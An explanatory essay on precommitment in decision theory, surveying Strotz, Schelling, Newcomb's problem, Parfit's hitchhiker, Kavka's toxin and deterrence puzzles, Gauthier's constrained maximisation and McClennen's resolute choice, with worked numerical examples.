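# Precommitment and rational choice: whether rational agents should bind themselves, and whether commitments are exceptions to expected utility

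## What precommitment is and when it helps a rational agent

Precommitment is any step an agent takes now to settle a choice it will face later. A saver who moves money into an account that stays locked until December precommits, and so does a general who burns the bridges behind the army. People pay to remove options, and in some situations those who fix their conduct in advance reliably end up richer or safer than those who decide afresh each time. This seems to conflict with the usual picture of rational choice, in which an extra option can do no harm because the agent can ignore it. A problem arises when the time comes to act and the act an agent settled on is worse for it than another still available. Economists began to analyse self-binding in the 1950s, and philosophers have argued since the 1970s over whether a perfectly rational agent would go through with such an act.

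The standard of rationality in that argument is expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given the act:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o), summed over the outcomes o.

An act with a 60% chance of an outcome worth 100 and a 40% chance of one worth 20 has an expected utility of 60 + 8 = 68. An agent maximises expected utility when it picks an act and no alternative has a higher expected utility. An idealised agent calculates without error, has stable preferences and updates its beliefs correctly on evidence. People fall short in all three ways, so a good reason for a person to precommit may not apply to an idealised agent.

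Precommitment takes three forms. An agent can remove later options, as the saver does. In the extreme case, called binding, the agent irrevocably fixes the later act and makes no later decision. An agent can also keep the options but change their payoffs, for example by giving a friend $500 to keep if the agent breaks its word. An outside arrangement that removes later options or penalizes them is a commitment device. The third form is a resolution, a firm intention meant to withstand later temptation without such a device.

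### Four test cases

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A predictor with an excellent record sets a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box in front of the agent. Before the agent chooses, the predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it foresaw the agent taking only that box, or left it empty if it foresaw the agent taking both.

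| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever way the agent chooses, and utility equals money. Using the probabilities conditional on each act, taking only the opaque box (one-boxing) is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. But the money is already in the box or it is not, and either way taking both pays $1,000 more. Decision theorists disagree about whether to use these conditional probabilities. Evidential decision theory ranks acts by how good the news would be that one had performed them, and recommends taking one box. Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they would bring about, and recommends taking both. The two camps do agree about precommitment. According to LessWrong's *Pre-Commitment*,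 a reference page on a forum that often discusses decision theory, two-boxers typically grant that an agent could have secured the million by precommitting before the prediction, but hold that afterwards it is too late.

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the large box only if it foresaw that the agent, on seeing the money there, would take only that box and leave the $1,000 in the other. An agent who sees the large box full knows that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 and taking only the large one pays $1,000,000. But agents disposed to take both boxes hardly ever find the large one full.

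The third case comes from Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. In its now common form, a driver who cares only about money finds an agent stranded in a desert without cash. The driver offers a ride to town in return for $1,000 on arrival, and can tell from the agent's face whether it would pay. If it would not, the driver leaves it in the desert. But once the agent reaches town, it is already safe and gains nothing by paying.

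Blackmail is the fourth case. Suppose a blackmailer holds a letter whose publication would cost the victim $50,000, and asks for $10,000 to keep it private. Publishing would also cost the blackmailer perhaps $1,000 in legal risk. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a 1959 lecture by Daniel Ellsberg that RAND published in 1968, analyses games of this kind. The victim resists or complies, and the threatener accepts or punishes. Because punishing also hurts the threatener, the threat is implausible at first. In this example, paying has the higher expected utility if the victim thinks the chance of publication after a refusal is above 20%. But a blackmailer who was certain that this victim never pays would have had no reason to make the demand.

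### An agent on its own

An idealised agent facing a finite series of choices, with no predictor, driver or blackmailer, can rank every policy before the series begins. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to each situation the agent might meet. Each situation in which the agent would make its last choice contributes one term to a policy's expected utility. That term is the probability of reaching the situation multiplied by the expected utility, there, of the act the policy assigns. Changing the act in one final situation changes only that situation's term. So the best policy assigns to each final situation whichever act has the highest expected utility given what the agent will know by then.

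An agent that reaches the situation without having bound itself faces the same comparison it faced when planning. Its preferences are the same and its beliefs have changed only by updating on what it has learned, so it reaches the same answer or an equally good one. Once the last choices are settled, the same reasoning applies to the choices just before them, and so on back to the start. The plan that looked best at the outset therefore still looks best at every later point, and the agent carries it out without being bound to it.

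Such an agent therefore gains nothing by binding itself, and it can lose a good deal. Suppose the agent must choose next year between a venture worth 100 if demand holds up and 20 if it does not, and a safe investment worth 60 either way. It thinks there is a 60% chance that demand will hold up, and by next year it will know. If it binds itself today to a single investment, the venture is the better choice, with an expected value of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68. If it waits, it can choose the venture if demand holds up and the safe investment if it does not, which raises the expected value by 16, to 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 60 = 84. A commitment to follow that same conditional plan would also be worth 84, but the agent can get this value without committing.

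Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, thought this drawback largely explained why people do not precommit far more often. He argued that they are unsure of both their future tastes and their future opportunities, and will give something up to keep a wider range of choice.

The argument depends on all its premises. With an infinite series of choices, even a lone agent may gain by binding itself. If the agent's preferences change, it no longer makes the same comparison later. And if someone else acts on a prediction of what the agent would do in a situation, the probability of reaching that situation depends on what the agent would choose there, so changing the choice alters more than one term of the sum. For example, the hitchhiker's policy of paying lowers the value of being in town by $1,000 but raises the chance of getting there.

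### When the later self wants something else

Strotz worked out what follows when preferences shift in a predictable way. He imagined a consumer who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over a period of time. Judged at date τ, a plan C has the value

∫ λ(t − τ) × u[C(t), t] dt,

where u is the satisfaction from consuming at date t and λ is a weight that depends only on how far away t is. He was careful to separate this from caring about a particular date. Somebody may prize champagne on 26 September because it is a birthday, and that preference does not change as September approaches. A weight for sheer nearness does change, since the date keeps getting nearer.

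Strotz showed that a consumer who re-examines a plan at each moment will stick to it only if the discount function is λ(t) = k^t for some constant k, so that each further unit of delay shrinks a payoff by the same proportion. Anyone who discounts in any other way will tend to abandon the original plan even if everything they expected comes true. Economists call this dynamic inconsistency. Shefrin (2025) gives the everyday example of putting off until tomorrow what one could do today, and then doing the same when tomorrow comes.

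*Commitment*, a chapter of Collins's notes on behavioural economics, gives a numerical example of the reversal. A worker wants a jacket that takes three months to save for. She values every payoff after the present month at half, however far off it is.

| Plan | Month 0 | Month 1 | Month 2 | Value judged in month 0 | Value judged in month 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save throughout | 0 | 0 | 45 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
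| Save, then spend from month 1 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Spend throughout | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | – |
| Put the jacket on lay-by | −1 | 0 | 45 | 21.5 | – |

In month 0, both later months are in the future, so the worker halves their payoffs and prefers saving, worth 22.5, to switching to spending, worth 15. A month later, the 20 from spending is available at once and counts in full, so spending is worth 20 + 5 = 25, while saving is still worth 22.5. The worker therefore spends, even though only time has passed.

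Discounting at a constant rate would not produce this. Suppose instead that each month of delay halves a payoff's value, so that money two months away counts for a quarter. Looking ahead from month 0, the worker then values saving at 11.25 and spending from month 1 at 12.5. When month 1 arrives, the values are 22.5 and 25, so the worker still prefers spending. This worker never saves for the jacket but never planned to, and so has no use for a commitment device. Strotz called this the harmony case and wrote that precommitment is never attractive to such a person, even when the future is certain.

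For the others he described two ways of coping. One is consistent planning, in which the agent discards any plan that they will not follow and chooses the best of the rest. A worker who foresees spending in month 1 knows that "save throughout" is unavailable, whatever value the table gives it. That leaves spending throughout, worth 20, and saving for one month to no purpose, worth 15, so the worker spends from the start. The other is precommitment. Suppose a shop offers lay-by, under which it reserves the jacket for a deposit and a fee worth 1 unit of utility, and the worker can no longer get at the money. Lay-by is worth 21.5, more than any plan the worker would carry out without it. It is strictly worse than saving unaided, so a worker who could count on saving next month would never pay the fee.

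A device can also penalize an option instead of removing it. Collins describes a smoker who also halves all later payoffs, and who can get 5 from smoking next month or 8 from better health the month after. When the time comes, smoking wins by 5 to 4. If the smoker has staked a sum worth 5, to be paid afterwards if they smoke, then smoking is worth 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, while abstaining is still worth 4. The smoker abstains and keeps the stake, so the penalty takes nothing from them in this model, which assumes that they foresee everything correctly.

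Strotz saw precommitment in everyday arrangements such as Christmas savings clubs with poor returns, insurance policies and enlistment in the army. He chose to receive his own university salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, and gave up the interest. He added that later regretting a precommitment is not a sign that it was a mistake, since it would have had no purpose without that regret.

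Whether the worker gains from the lay-by agreement depends on which month's preferences are used to judge it. The agreement is worth having according to the worker's preferences in month 0, but according to those in month 1 it leaves the worker 2.5 worse off, the gap between spending and holding out. Strotz saw this difficulty and did not claim to resolve it. He described the individual over time as "an infinity of individuals", whose competing claims are as hard to weigh as those of different people. His theory shows that a person whose preferences will shift has reason to bind the later self, but it doesn't show this for an idealised agent, whose preferences by definition don't change.

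### When other people respond

An agent with stable preferences can still have reason to precommit, because doing so can change what other people expect. The economist Thomas Schelling, working independently of Strotz, wrote in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In a short memoir, *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled that the idea came to him in graduate school while he was reading reviews of the founding treatise on game theory. Most later writers know the essay from his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, where he reprinted it.

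Schelling's simplest illustration is a house that the seller knows is worth $20,000 to the buyer. The buyer wants to pay $16,000, but he can't convincingly refuse to pay more, because both parties know he would if pressed. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total. Since any price above $16,000 would now cost him more than the house is worth to him, the seller can take $16,000 or keep the house. Schelling noted that the seller might offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, so the bet only helps if the third party is hard to reach or unwilling to deal.

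The kidnapper case is closer to Parfit's hitchhiker. A kidnapper has lost his nerve and would like to free his victim, but fears that the victim would then go to the police. The victim would gladly promise silence, but once free he would have every reason to inform and nothing to stop him. Both men therefore want a way to make the promise believable. Schelling suggested that the victim confess to an act that would expose him to blackmail or, if he has no such secret, commit one in front of his captor. The kidnapper can then let him go, because the threat of blackmail gives the victim a reason to stay silent.

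Nobody's preferences change in this story. The victim wants most of all to live and, after that, to see the kidnapper caught. His future ability to inform on the kidnapper hurts him because the kidnapper can foresee it and acts on that forecast. Schelling compared the victim's position to a company's "right" to be sued, which looks like a liability once a suit arrives but is what makes anyone willing to lend to the company.

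Threats work the same way, except that the agent commits to harming the other party rather than benefiting them. Someone who threatens mutual harm has no incentive to carry it out, before or after the other party acts, but does have an incentive to become bound to do so, because a threat that succeeds never has to be carried out. Ellsberg's lecture lists four ways to make such a threat plausible: bind oneself irrevocably, put up forfeits, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational. The first two are the two kinds of commitment device already described. The last two change the victim's beliefs but not the threatener's real options and payoffs.

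Precommitment can help even an idealised agent in Schelling's cases, but not in Strotz's. Flawless calculation and steady preferences would not free a kidnapping victim, and might keep him captive, because a kidnapper who knows that his victim is a perfect maximiser can predict what he will do once free. In practice, precommitment helps only if the other party sees the commitment, finds it credible and responds to it; otherwise the agent gives up flexibility for nothing.

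### Ulysses, and what a device leaves unexplained

The social theorist Jon Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, separates strategic precommitment, which roughly covers Schelling's cases, from nonstrategic precommitment, which roughly covers Strotz's. He had made the nonstrategic kind famous with his 1979 book *Ulysses and the Sirens*. In Homer's story, Ulysses must sail past singers whose song lures crews to shipwreck, so he has his men plug their own ears and tie him to the mast. Strotz had already used the scene as his epigraph, but Elster read it as a lesson about imperfect rationality. On his reading, people can make rational plans but are weak in carrying them out. If they know this, they can still act as they rationally planned by making arrangements that don't rely on willpower. In the later chapter *Responding to Irrationality*, he used the phrase "second-best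 rationality" for such precautions against foreseen lapses. For example, a smoker might announce to friends that she is quitting, so that a relapse would embarrass her.

Verbeek (2007), in *Rational Self-Commitment*, restates Elster's strict definition of self-binding. An agent commits itself when it acts now to remove some of its later options without adding any, and when this is easier than doing the preferred act later without help. Verbeek's example is a Ulysses who is walking home to dinner past a bar called the Sirens, where his friends are drinking. Whether he expects his reason to fail or his preferences to change at the door, Elster's advice is to take another street.

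On all three accounts, choosing a device and acting under it are both ordinary maximising. The worker who chooses lay-by picks the highest-valued plan that would actually be carried out. The house buyer turns down $17,000 because the forfeit would leave him worse off if he bought at that price. Nobody in these cases chooses an act with lower expected utility than another available at the time. The device has removed the better alternative or made it worse.

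Resolutions are harder to classify. Collins describes a borderline case in which a woman allows herself a massage only if she exercises first. The massage raises the value of exercise from 4 to 7, above the 6 she gets from television, so she exercises. But only her own rule makes the massage depend on exercise. She could watch television and have the massage anyway, so, as Collins concedes, this is not strictly a commitment device.

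One response is to treat a resolution as a precommitment device after all. According to Verbeek, the philosopher Scott Shapiro argues that a genuine decision removes the rejected option, so once Ulysses has really decided to go home, he can no longer enter the bar. Verbeek objects that deciding would then cure weakness of will, and that this leaves no room for people who decide, change course and deserve criticism for it. Verbeek thinks the decision gives Ulysses a reason to walk past the bar but leaves him able to go in. The case for deciding early, however, is that Ulysses distrusts his last-minute judgement, and an idealised agent has no such distrust.

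An idealised agent in Parfit's hitchhiker case has posted no forfeit, and no one will enforce its promise to pay the driver. Once it is safely in town, it can pay or walk away, and walking away leaves it $1,000 richer.

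## Whether keeping a costly commitment can be rational, from 1978 to the 1990s

The hitchhiker in Parfit's desert benefits from being someone who will pay, even though paying leaves him worse off. Philosophers first examined this conflict closely in the debate over nuclear weapons, where a commitment to retaliate might prevent a war but keeping it would mean killing millions of people to no purpose. They disagreed over whether an idealised agent would keep such a commitment and, if not, whether it could make one at all.

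### The deterrence paradox

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, described a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by intending to retaliate. It expects the intention to deter its rival, and it fears that leaks or espionage would expose a bluff. But if the rival attacked anyway, the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to strike back. Retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people, set back the world's recovery and perhaps add enough fallout to destroy the human race.

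Kavka's reasons were moral, but the same problem arises for an agent that maximises expected utility and wants only to minimise harm. Suppose that an attack would do 100 units of harm and retaliation another 100, and that intending to retaliate would cut the chance of an attack from 50% to 5%. A nation that forms the intention, and would act on it, faces an expected harm of 0.05 × 200 = 10, compared with 0.5 × 100 = 50 for a nation without the intention. After an attack, however, retaliating would raise the total harm from 100 to 200.

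Kavka drew three paradoxes from the case. In the first, it is right to form an intention to do something one knows would be wrong. Moralists as different as Aquinas, Kant and Bentham had assumed this was impossible. That assumption is reasonable when an intention matters only because it leads to the act. But a deterrent intention also has what Kavka called autonomous effects, which occur whether or not the agent carries it out. If the intention deters, the occasion for acting never arises, and an agent can want to have the intention without wanting to do the act.

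The second paradox is that a rational and morally good agent cannot form this intention, although a vengeful one could. A rational agent's intentions depend on the reasons it sees for acting, and this agent knows that it would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate. It could vow to retaliate, but Kavka counted that only as trying to form the intention. He explained the paradox by noting that an intention is the end of one act, forming the intention, and the beginning of another, carrying it out. The two acts usually deserve the same verdict, but in this case forming the intention is right and carrying it out would be wrong.

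If the agent cannot form the intention simply by deciding to, it may have to change its own character first. In the third paradox, a good agent may therefore be right to corrupt itself, for instance through a re-education programme that teaches it to value revenge above innocent lives. Strategists had already discussed handing control of the weapons to people known to want revenge, or to a machine that retaliates automatically. Kavka pointed out that an agent's own future self could fill the same role.

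He thought real cases would be rare, since bluffing is generally a promising alternative. The second paradox still matters because it suggests that flawless reasoning can prevent an agent from getting what it wants in the easiest way.

### The toxin puzzle

In 1983 Kavka published a second case, *The Toxin Puzzle*, which involves no rival to deter and no moral question. A billionaire offers an agent $1 million for intending, at midnight tonight, to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks for the intention at midnight. If the scanner detects it, the money reaches the agent's bank account in the morning, hours before the time for drinking. The agent may then decide not to drink and still keep the money. The rules forbid side bets, hypnotists and deliberate forgetting, so no commitment device is available.

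Suppose that the agent would pay $10,000 to avoid the illness.

| | Drinks the toxin | Does not drink |
|---|---|---|
| Intends at midnight to drink | $990,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Does not intend to drink | −$10,000 | $0 |

Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, breaks Kavka's reasoning into steps. By tomorrow afternoon the agent either has the million or does not, and nothing it does then can change that. So it will have no good reason to drink the toxin and a substantial reason not to, and it already knows this tonight. No one can intend to do what they correctly believe they will have no good reason to do, so the agent cannot form the intention and does not win the money.

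Most people feel that a million dollars ought to be enough to bring about almost any intention, and someone who is vague about how tomorrow will go may manage to form this one. An idealised agent can't rely on vagueness. To intend to drink, it must expect to drink, and it correctly expects to do whatever will then have the highest expected utility. It therefore can't plan to get the full million in the top right of the table. It can't get the outcome worth $990,000 either, unless drinking could be rational when the time comes.

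Van Hees and Roy (2007), in *Intentions, Decisions and Rationality*, explain why problems like the toxin puzzle don't arise more often. In most decision problems, an ideal agent's intentions are just its plan of action, and adding them to the model only breaks ties between equally good plans. In the toxin puzzle, the agent is paid for the intention itself. The demand that its acts be consistent with its intentions then conflicts with the demand that it maximise its payoff, though the two normally agree.

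### Constrained maximisation

The philosopher David Gauthier had argued since 1975 that the mistake is judging each act separately by its expected utility. His fullest statement, the 1986 book *Morals by Agreement*, uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. For example, a player who defects against a cooperator might get 1 and the cooperator 0, while two cooperators get 2/3 each and two defectors get 1/3 each. Each player gets 1/3 more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

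In Gauthier's terms, a straightforward maximiser always picks the act with the highest expected utility, and so defects. A constrained maximiser cooperates with players it expects to cooperate and defects against the rest. McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, notes that both may return cooperation for cooperation in repeated games, but only the constrained maximiser would still cooperate in a round it knows to be the last.

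Gauthier argued that an agent should choose the disposition with the highest expected utility. Where other people can tell constrained maximisers from straightforward ones, they will cooperate only with the constrained maximisers. It is then rational to be a constrained maximiser, and Gauthier concluded that it is also rational to perform the acts that express this disposition, even though defecting would yield more utility at the time. He hoped the argument would justify voluntary compliance with moral principles from instrumental rationality alone, as MacIntosh describes the project in *Two Gauthiers?*.

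The argument works only if people can read one another's dispositions. If they could do this perfectly, no one would ever exploit a constrained maximiser, but if they couldn't do it at all, a straightforward maximiser could pass for a cooperator and get a payoff of 1 each time. Gauthier assumed that people are "translucent", meaning that they can judge one another's dispositions better than by guessing, but not with certainty.

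How visible do they need to be? Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p, and otherwise both defect. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, it mistakes the other for a cooperator and suffers exploitation with probability q, and otherwise both defect. The expected utilities of the two dispositions are then:

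Constrained: r[(2/3)p + (1/3)(1 − p)] + (1 − r)(1/3)(1 − q) = 1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3

Straightforward: r[q + (1/3)(1 − q)] + (1 − r)(1/3) = 1/3 + 2rq/3

Constraint has the higher expected utility when rp − (1 − r)q > 2rq. Dividing by rq gives Gauthier's condition for these payoffs:

p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/r.

If half the population are constrained maximisers, r = 1/2 and p/q must exceed 3 for constraint to be worth more than straightforward maximising. Suppose constrained maximisers recognise each other 60% of the time. If straightforward maximisers exploit them in 10% of meetings, constraint is worth about 0.417 and straightforward maximising about 0.367. At 20%, both are worth 0.4. At 30%, constraint is worth 0.383 and straightforward maximising 0.433.

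The condition is harder to meet where cooperators are scarce. If they make up a tenth of the population, mutual recognition must be more than eleven times as likely as exploitation, so the first few cooperators in a society of straightforward maximisers would need to be excellent judges of character. Meeting the condition shows only that the disposition to cooperate is advantageous. Whether the cooperative act is rational depends on Gauthier's further step from the rationality of the disposition to that of the act.

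### Rational irrationality

Parfit rejected that step in *Reasons and Persons*. In one of his examples, a robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot his children unless he opens the safe. The man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a short time, and he begs the robber to kill the children because he loves them. Threats no longer affect him, so the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. Parfit called this a case of rational irrationality, because taking the drug was rational but the ravings it caused were not. He likewise saw no reason to call a costly act rational just because it comes from a useful disposition.

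On this view, the hitchhiker should, if possible, become someone who will pay, even though paying will be irrational. The philosopher David Lewis took a similar view of deterrence in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984). He sided with Kavka against Gauthier, holding that it may be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to fulfil.

Gauthier replied to Parfit at length in *Assure and Threaten* (1994). He thought that Parfit's position gets its appeal from a comparison with belief. A person may gain from holding a false belief, but the gain doesn't make it true, because truth is a standard independent of how people form their beliefs. Gauthier denied that acts have a comparable standard. On his account, an act is rational if a rational way of deliberating would select it, and a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes the agent's life go best. Its benefits include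 both the acts it selects and the options it opens up, such as the neighbour's willingness to cooperate.

Gauthier granted that the opposing view is formally consistent, but he objected that it makes rational deliberation self-defeating, since people who deliberate well must hope to become people who deliberate badly. That is uncomfortable, but it isn't clearly a fault in a theory of which acts are rational. The robber would have left a less rational man alone, but that result depends on the robber as much as on rationality. Gauthier's argument succeeds only if the right theory of rational choice has to be the one whose followers do best, which Parfit denied.

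### Why Gauthier gave up threats

Gauthier at first applied his reasoning to nuclear deterrence too. Under his 1984 rule, as MacIntosh (2013) states it in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, it is rational to form an intention if forming it maximises expected utility, and rational to carry it out if it was rational to form. In the example above, the intention to retaliate lowers expected harm from 50 to 10. By this rule, a rational nation would therefore retaliate if its threat failed, bringing the total harm to 200.

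MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, reports Mark Vorobej's objection to the rule that rational acts are those that express the best disposition. The disposition to retaliate has the highest expected utility before an attack, but the disposition to hold back has the highest afterwards, so the rule itself makes holding back rational once the bombs have fallen. Gauthier answered that the agent had already allowed for possible failure when it chose the disposition, and would be counting that possibility twice if it now reconsidered. MacIntosh disagreed, because deterrence was still possible at the time of the first calculation but not at the time of the second.

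By 1994 Gauthier had abandoned his defence of deterrence for reasons of his own. He started from a story adapted from Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later, and both men would do better by harvesting together. The neighbour will help first only if he expects help in return. But the farmer is about to retire to Florida, so once his own harvest is in, returning the help would take work and bring him no benefit. The farmer is a poor liar and the neighbour is a good judge of sincerity. If the farmer chooses each act by its expected utility, the neighbour will foresee that he won't return the help and will leave him to harvest alone.

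Gauthier therefore proposed a new test. An agent deciding whether to keep a commitment should compare how its life will go if it does with how its life would have gone if it had never committed itself. If keeping the commitment is at least as good, the agent should keep it, even if breaking it would be better still. Otherwise the commitment has proved foolish, and the agent should do whatever is now best. The farmer's commitment passes the test, because helping the neighbour leaves him worse off than not helping but still better off than if he had harvested alone.

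In a second story, the farmer and his neighbour maintain a lane together. The neighbour plans to stop contributing, because he knows that the farmer would rather do all the work than lose the lane. The farmer threatens to let the lane fall into ruin if he does. If the neighbour stops anyway and the farmer carries out the threat, the farmer will have no usable lane. Had he never made the threat, he would have maintained the lane alone, which he prefers to having none. So the farmer should not carry out the threat, and since he knows this in advance, he can't sincerely make it.

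| Commitment | 1984 rule: did forming the intention maximise expected utility? | 1994 rule: is keeping it at least as good as never having committed? |
|---|---|---|
| Return the neighbour's help | Yes, so help | Yes, so help |
| Drink the toxin | Yes, so drink | Yes, so drink |
| Carry out a threat that has failed | Yes, so carry it out | No, so hold back |

An agent has to honour an assurance after it has worked and brought the benefit, but has to carry out a threat only after it has failed, when no benefit offsets the loss from carrying it out. Gauthier thought that the agent also learns from the failure that making the threat was a mistake, however sensible it had seemed.

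The test must excuse some broken promises, but not too many. Gauthier imagined someone who promises to meet a friend come what may, forgetting that he needs to prepare for an important interview. He would have done better to promise nothing, so he may stay at home. A buyer who offers $100 for something the seller would have sold for $50 must still pay if it is worth $100 to him, because paying leaves him no worse off than if he had made no offer. If he could back out whenever he found that he might have struck a better bargain, sellers who knew this would refuse to deal with him.

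Risk creates a further problem. Suppose there is an 80% chance that exchanging help will be worth 8 to the farmer and a 20% chance that it will be worth nothing, while harvesting alone is worth 5. The exchange has an expected value of 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, so he would like to commit to it. But if he is unlucky, returning the help will leave him with 0 when he could have had 5, and by the 1994 test he should refuse. The most he can sincerely offer is to help if things go well. For the neighbour, harvesting alone is worth 9, exchanging help is worth 10 and helping for nothing is worth 0. The conditional offer is worth only 0.8 × 10 = 8 to him, so he turns it down. MacIntosh observes that such a risky assurance has the same structure as a threat.

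To recover some of these cases, Gauthier allowed agents to commit themselves to general policies. Suppose a company has a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts its prices. Retaliating may lose money on a particular occasion, but it is still rational if the company remains better off than if it had never adopted the policy. So the 1994 theory permits some threats, if they belong to a policy whose gains outweigh the losses from threats that fail. It rules out what Gauthier called apocalyptic threats, whose failure would lose more than the whole policy could ever gain, including the nuclear threats he had once defended.

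Gauthier admitted that this weakens his argument. An agent's rationality might prevent it from making a sincere apocalyptic threat that would save it from disaster. He had objected to the standard theory because its followers sometimes do worse as a result of being rational, and the same is true, in fewer cases, of followers of his own theory.

### Should a rational agent drink?

Gauthier's answer to the toxin puzzle follows from the same test. Drinking the toxin and having the million is better than never having formed the intention, so a rational agent drinks. Because it knows it will drink, it can form the intention and win. Gauthier supported this by imagining a couch with straps and a time lock that releases the toxin through a tube into the agent's mouth in the morning. If the billionaire accepted this as evidence of intention, a miserable night on the couch would be worth enduring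 for a million dollars. Making up one's mind to drink would achieve the same thing without the misery, so it must be at least as rational. But the couch leaves the agent no choice in the morning, whereas an agent that has only made up its mind can still pour the toxin away.

Levy relies on the same difference between intending and acting. Gauthier needs a principle that a rational intention makes the intended act rational, provided that circumstances turn out as expected. Usually the intention is rational because the act is. For example, it makes sense to intend to catch a train because it makes sense to catch it. In the toxin puzzle, the million dollars justifies the intention to drink, but drinking earns none of it.

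Levy argues that even if an intention counts as a promise to oneself, a promise made purely for profit creates no moral obligation and at most gives the agent a practical reason to look after its own overall interests. By the afternoon, refusing the toxin serves those interests better than drinking it. Gauthier is right that intending to drink the toxin and then drinking it is better than doing neither, but in Levy's view it could still be rational to form the intention and irrational to act on it.

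According to a more recent defence of expected utility theory, the toxin puzzle gives no reason to revise the theory. On this view, an agent with enough control over its intentions may rationally form the intention to drink the toxin, because it should judge the intention by its total payoff over the whole problem. The defence is supported by an example in which a refund replaces the toxin, and the agent receives $1 million if it intends tonight to hand back $1 tomorrow. It seems absurd that a rational agent couldn't form that intention.

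The example is persuasive about people, who would hardly notice the dollar, but an idealised agent that cares only about money will notice it. Once paid, the agent will prefer $1,000,000 to $999,999, and it can foresee this the night before. If foresight prevents the agent from forming the intention when the cost is $10,000, it also does so when the cost is $1. An agent that handed back the dollar because of the total payoff would be following a standard very close to the one Gauthier proposed as a revision.

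### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen, whose book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* appeared in 1990, approached the question by looking at how agents plan. Verbeek's *Justifying Rational Choice* illustrates McClennen's three kinds of chooser with a decision tree that has outcomes A, B and C. The agent first either takes B or goes on to a choice between A and C. At the start it ranks A first, B second and C third, but when only A and C remain it prefers C.

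The worker who wants a jacket has these preferences. For her, A is saving throughout, B is spending throughout, and C is saving for a month and then spending. She comes to prefer C once month 1 arrives.

| Kind of chooser | Month 0 | Month 1 | Result, as judged in month 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Saves, meaning to go on saving | Gives in and spends | C, worth 15 |
| Sophisticated | Foresees giving in, so spends at once | Goes on spending | B, worth 20 |
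| Resolute | Saves, meaning to go on saving | Saves, because that was the plan | A, worth 22.5 |

The sophisticated chooser does what Strotz called consistent planning. The resolute chooser does better, even than she would with the lay-by agreement, because she pays no fee. But she gives up the principle McClennen called separability, that an agent should judge the rest of a plan as if it were choosing for the first time. The other two choosers both obey this principle. An agent loses nothing by obeying it if its preferences never shift and it faces no one who can predict it.

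McClennen also applied resolute choice to people whose preferences stay the same. The farmer in Gauthier's story always wants to receive help and give none, but he can't get this because his neighbour can tell that he doesn't intend to return the help. McClennen argued that in the Prisoner's Dilemma, rational players who know each other to be rational should cooperate for their own sake, because cooperation is the best result they can actually reach.

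McClennen differed from Gauthier over how to describe such an agent. He held that a resolute agent never acts against its preferences at the time of choice. It ranks acts partly by the plans to which they belong, so it may prefer returning help as part of an agreement to withholding it, even though it would prefer to withhold help if it considered the two outcomes on their own. He argued that such context-dependent preferences can be rational because they are useful. This makes the resolute agent a maximiser again, but it doesn't solve the hitchhiker's problem. The hitchhiker in the original problem cares only about money. If it now also cares about completing its plan, it is a different agent, and if it doesn't, it still loses $1,000 by paying.

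Both men argued that their agents' way of choosing must be rational because those agents end up with more. Verbeek reports David Velleman's objection that such success can justify the choice of an act or a plan, but not the selection of a method for choosing. If selecting a method were itself a practical decision, the agent would need a method for making it, and the dispute is about which method is correct. Verbeek concludes that success is relevant but neither necessary nor sufficient. He thinks any of the three ways of planning may be acceptable in the right circumstances.

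### MacIntosh's dilemma

Gauthier and McClennen both need an agent that could break its commitment but rationally keeps it. MacIntosh argued that no such agent is possible if its preferences stay the same. Once the nation has been attacked, it should drop its disposition to retaliate if it can, because keeping it would only add pointless harm, and its rival could have foreseen this. If it cannot drop the disposition, what it does next isn't a free choice. MacIntosh compares a disposition that can't be dropped to a reflex or a dead man's switch. Installing one may be wise, but that does not make the retaliation it triggers a rational act.

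The farmer faces the same dilemma once his crops are harvested. His disposition to return help can bring him no further benefit, and he would profit from losing it. MacIntosh calls this the reversion problem and holds that it defeats Gauthier's 1994 theory as well as his earlier one.

An irrevocable disposition is a way of binding oneself by purely mental means. The philosopher Howard Sobel had suggested that someone who must not answer the door could handcuff herself to the stove "all in her head". Mintoff (2002), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, objects that such an inner handcuff is not an intention. A person in handcuffs may be desperate to open the door but unable to, even after realising that she has made a bad mistake. Someone who intends an act favours it and can still reconsider.

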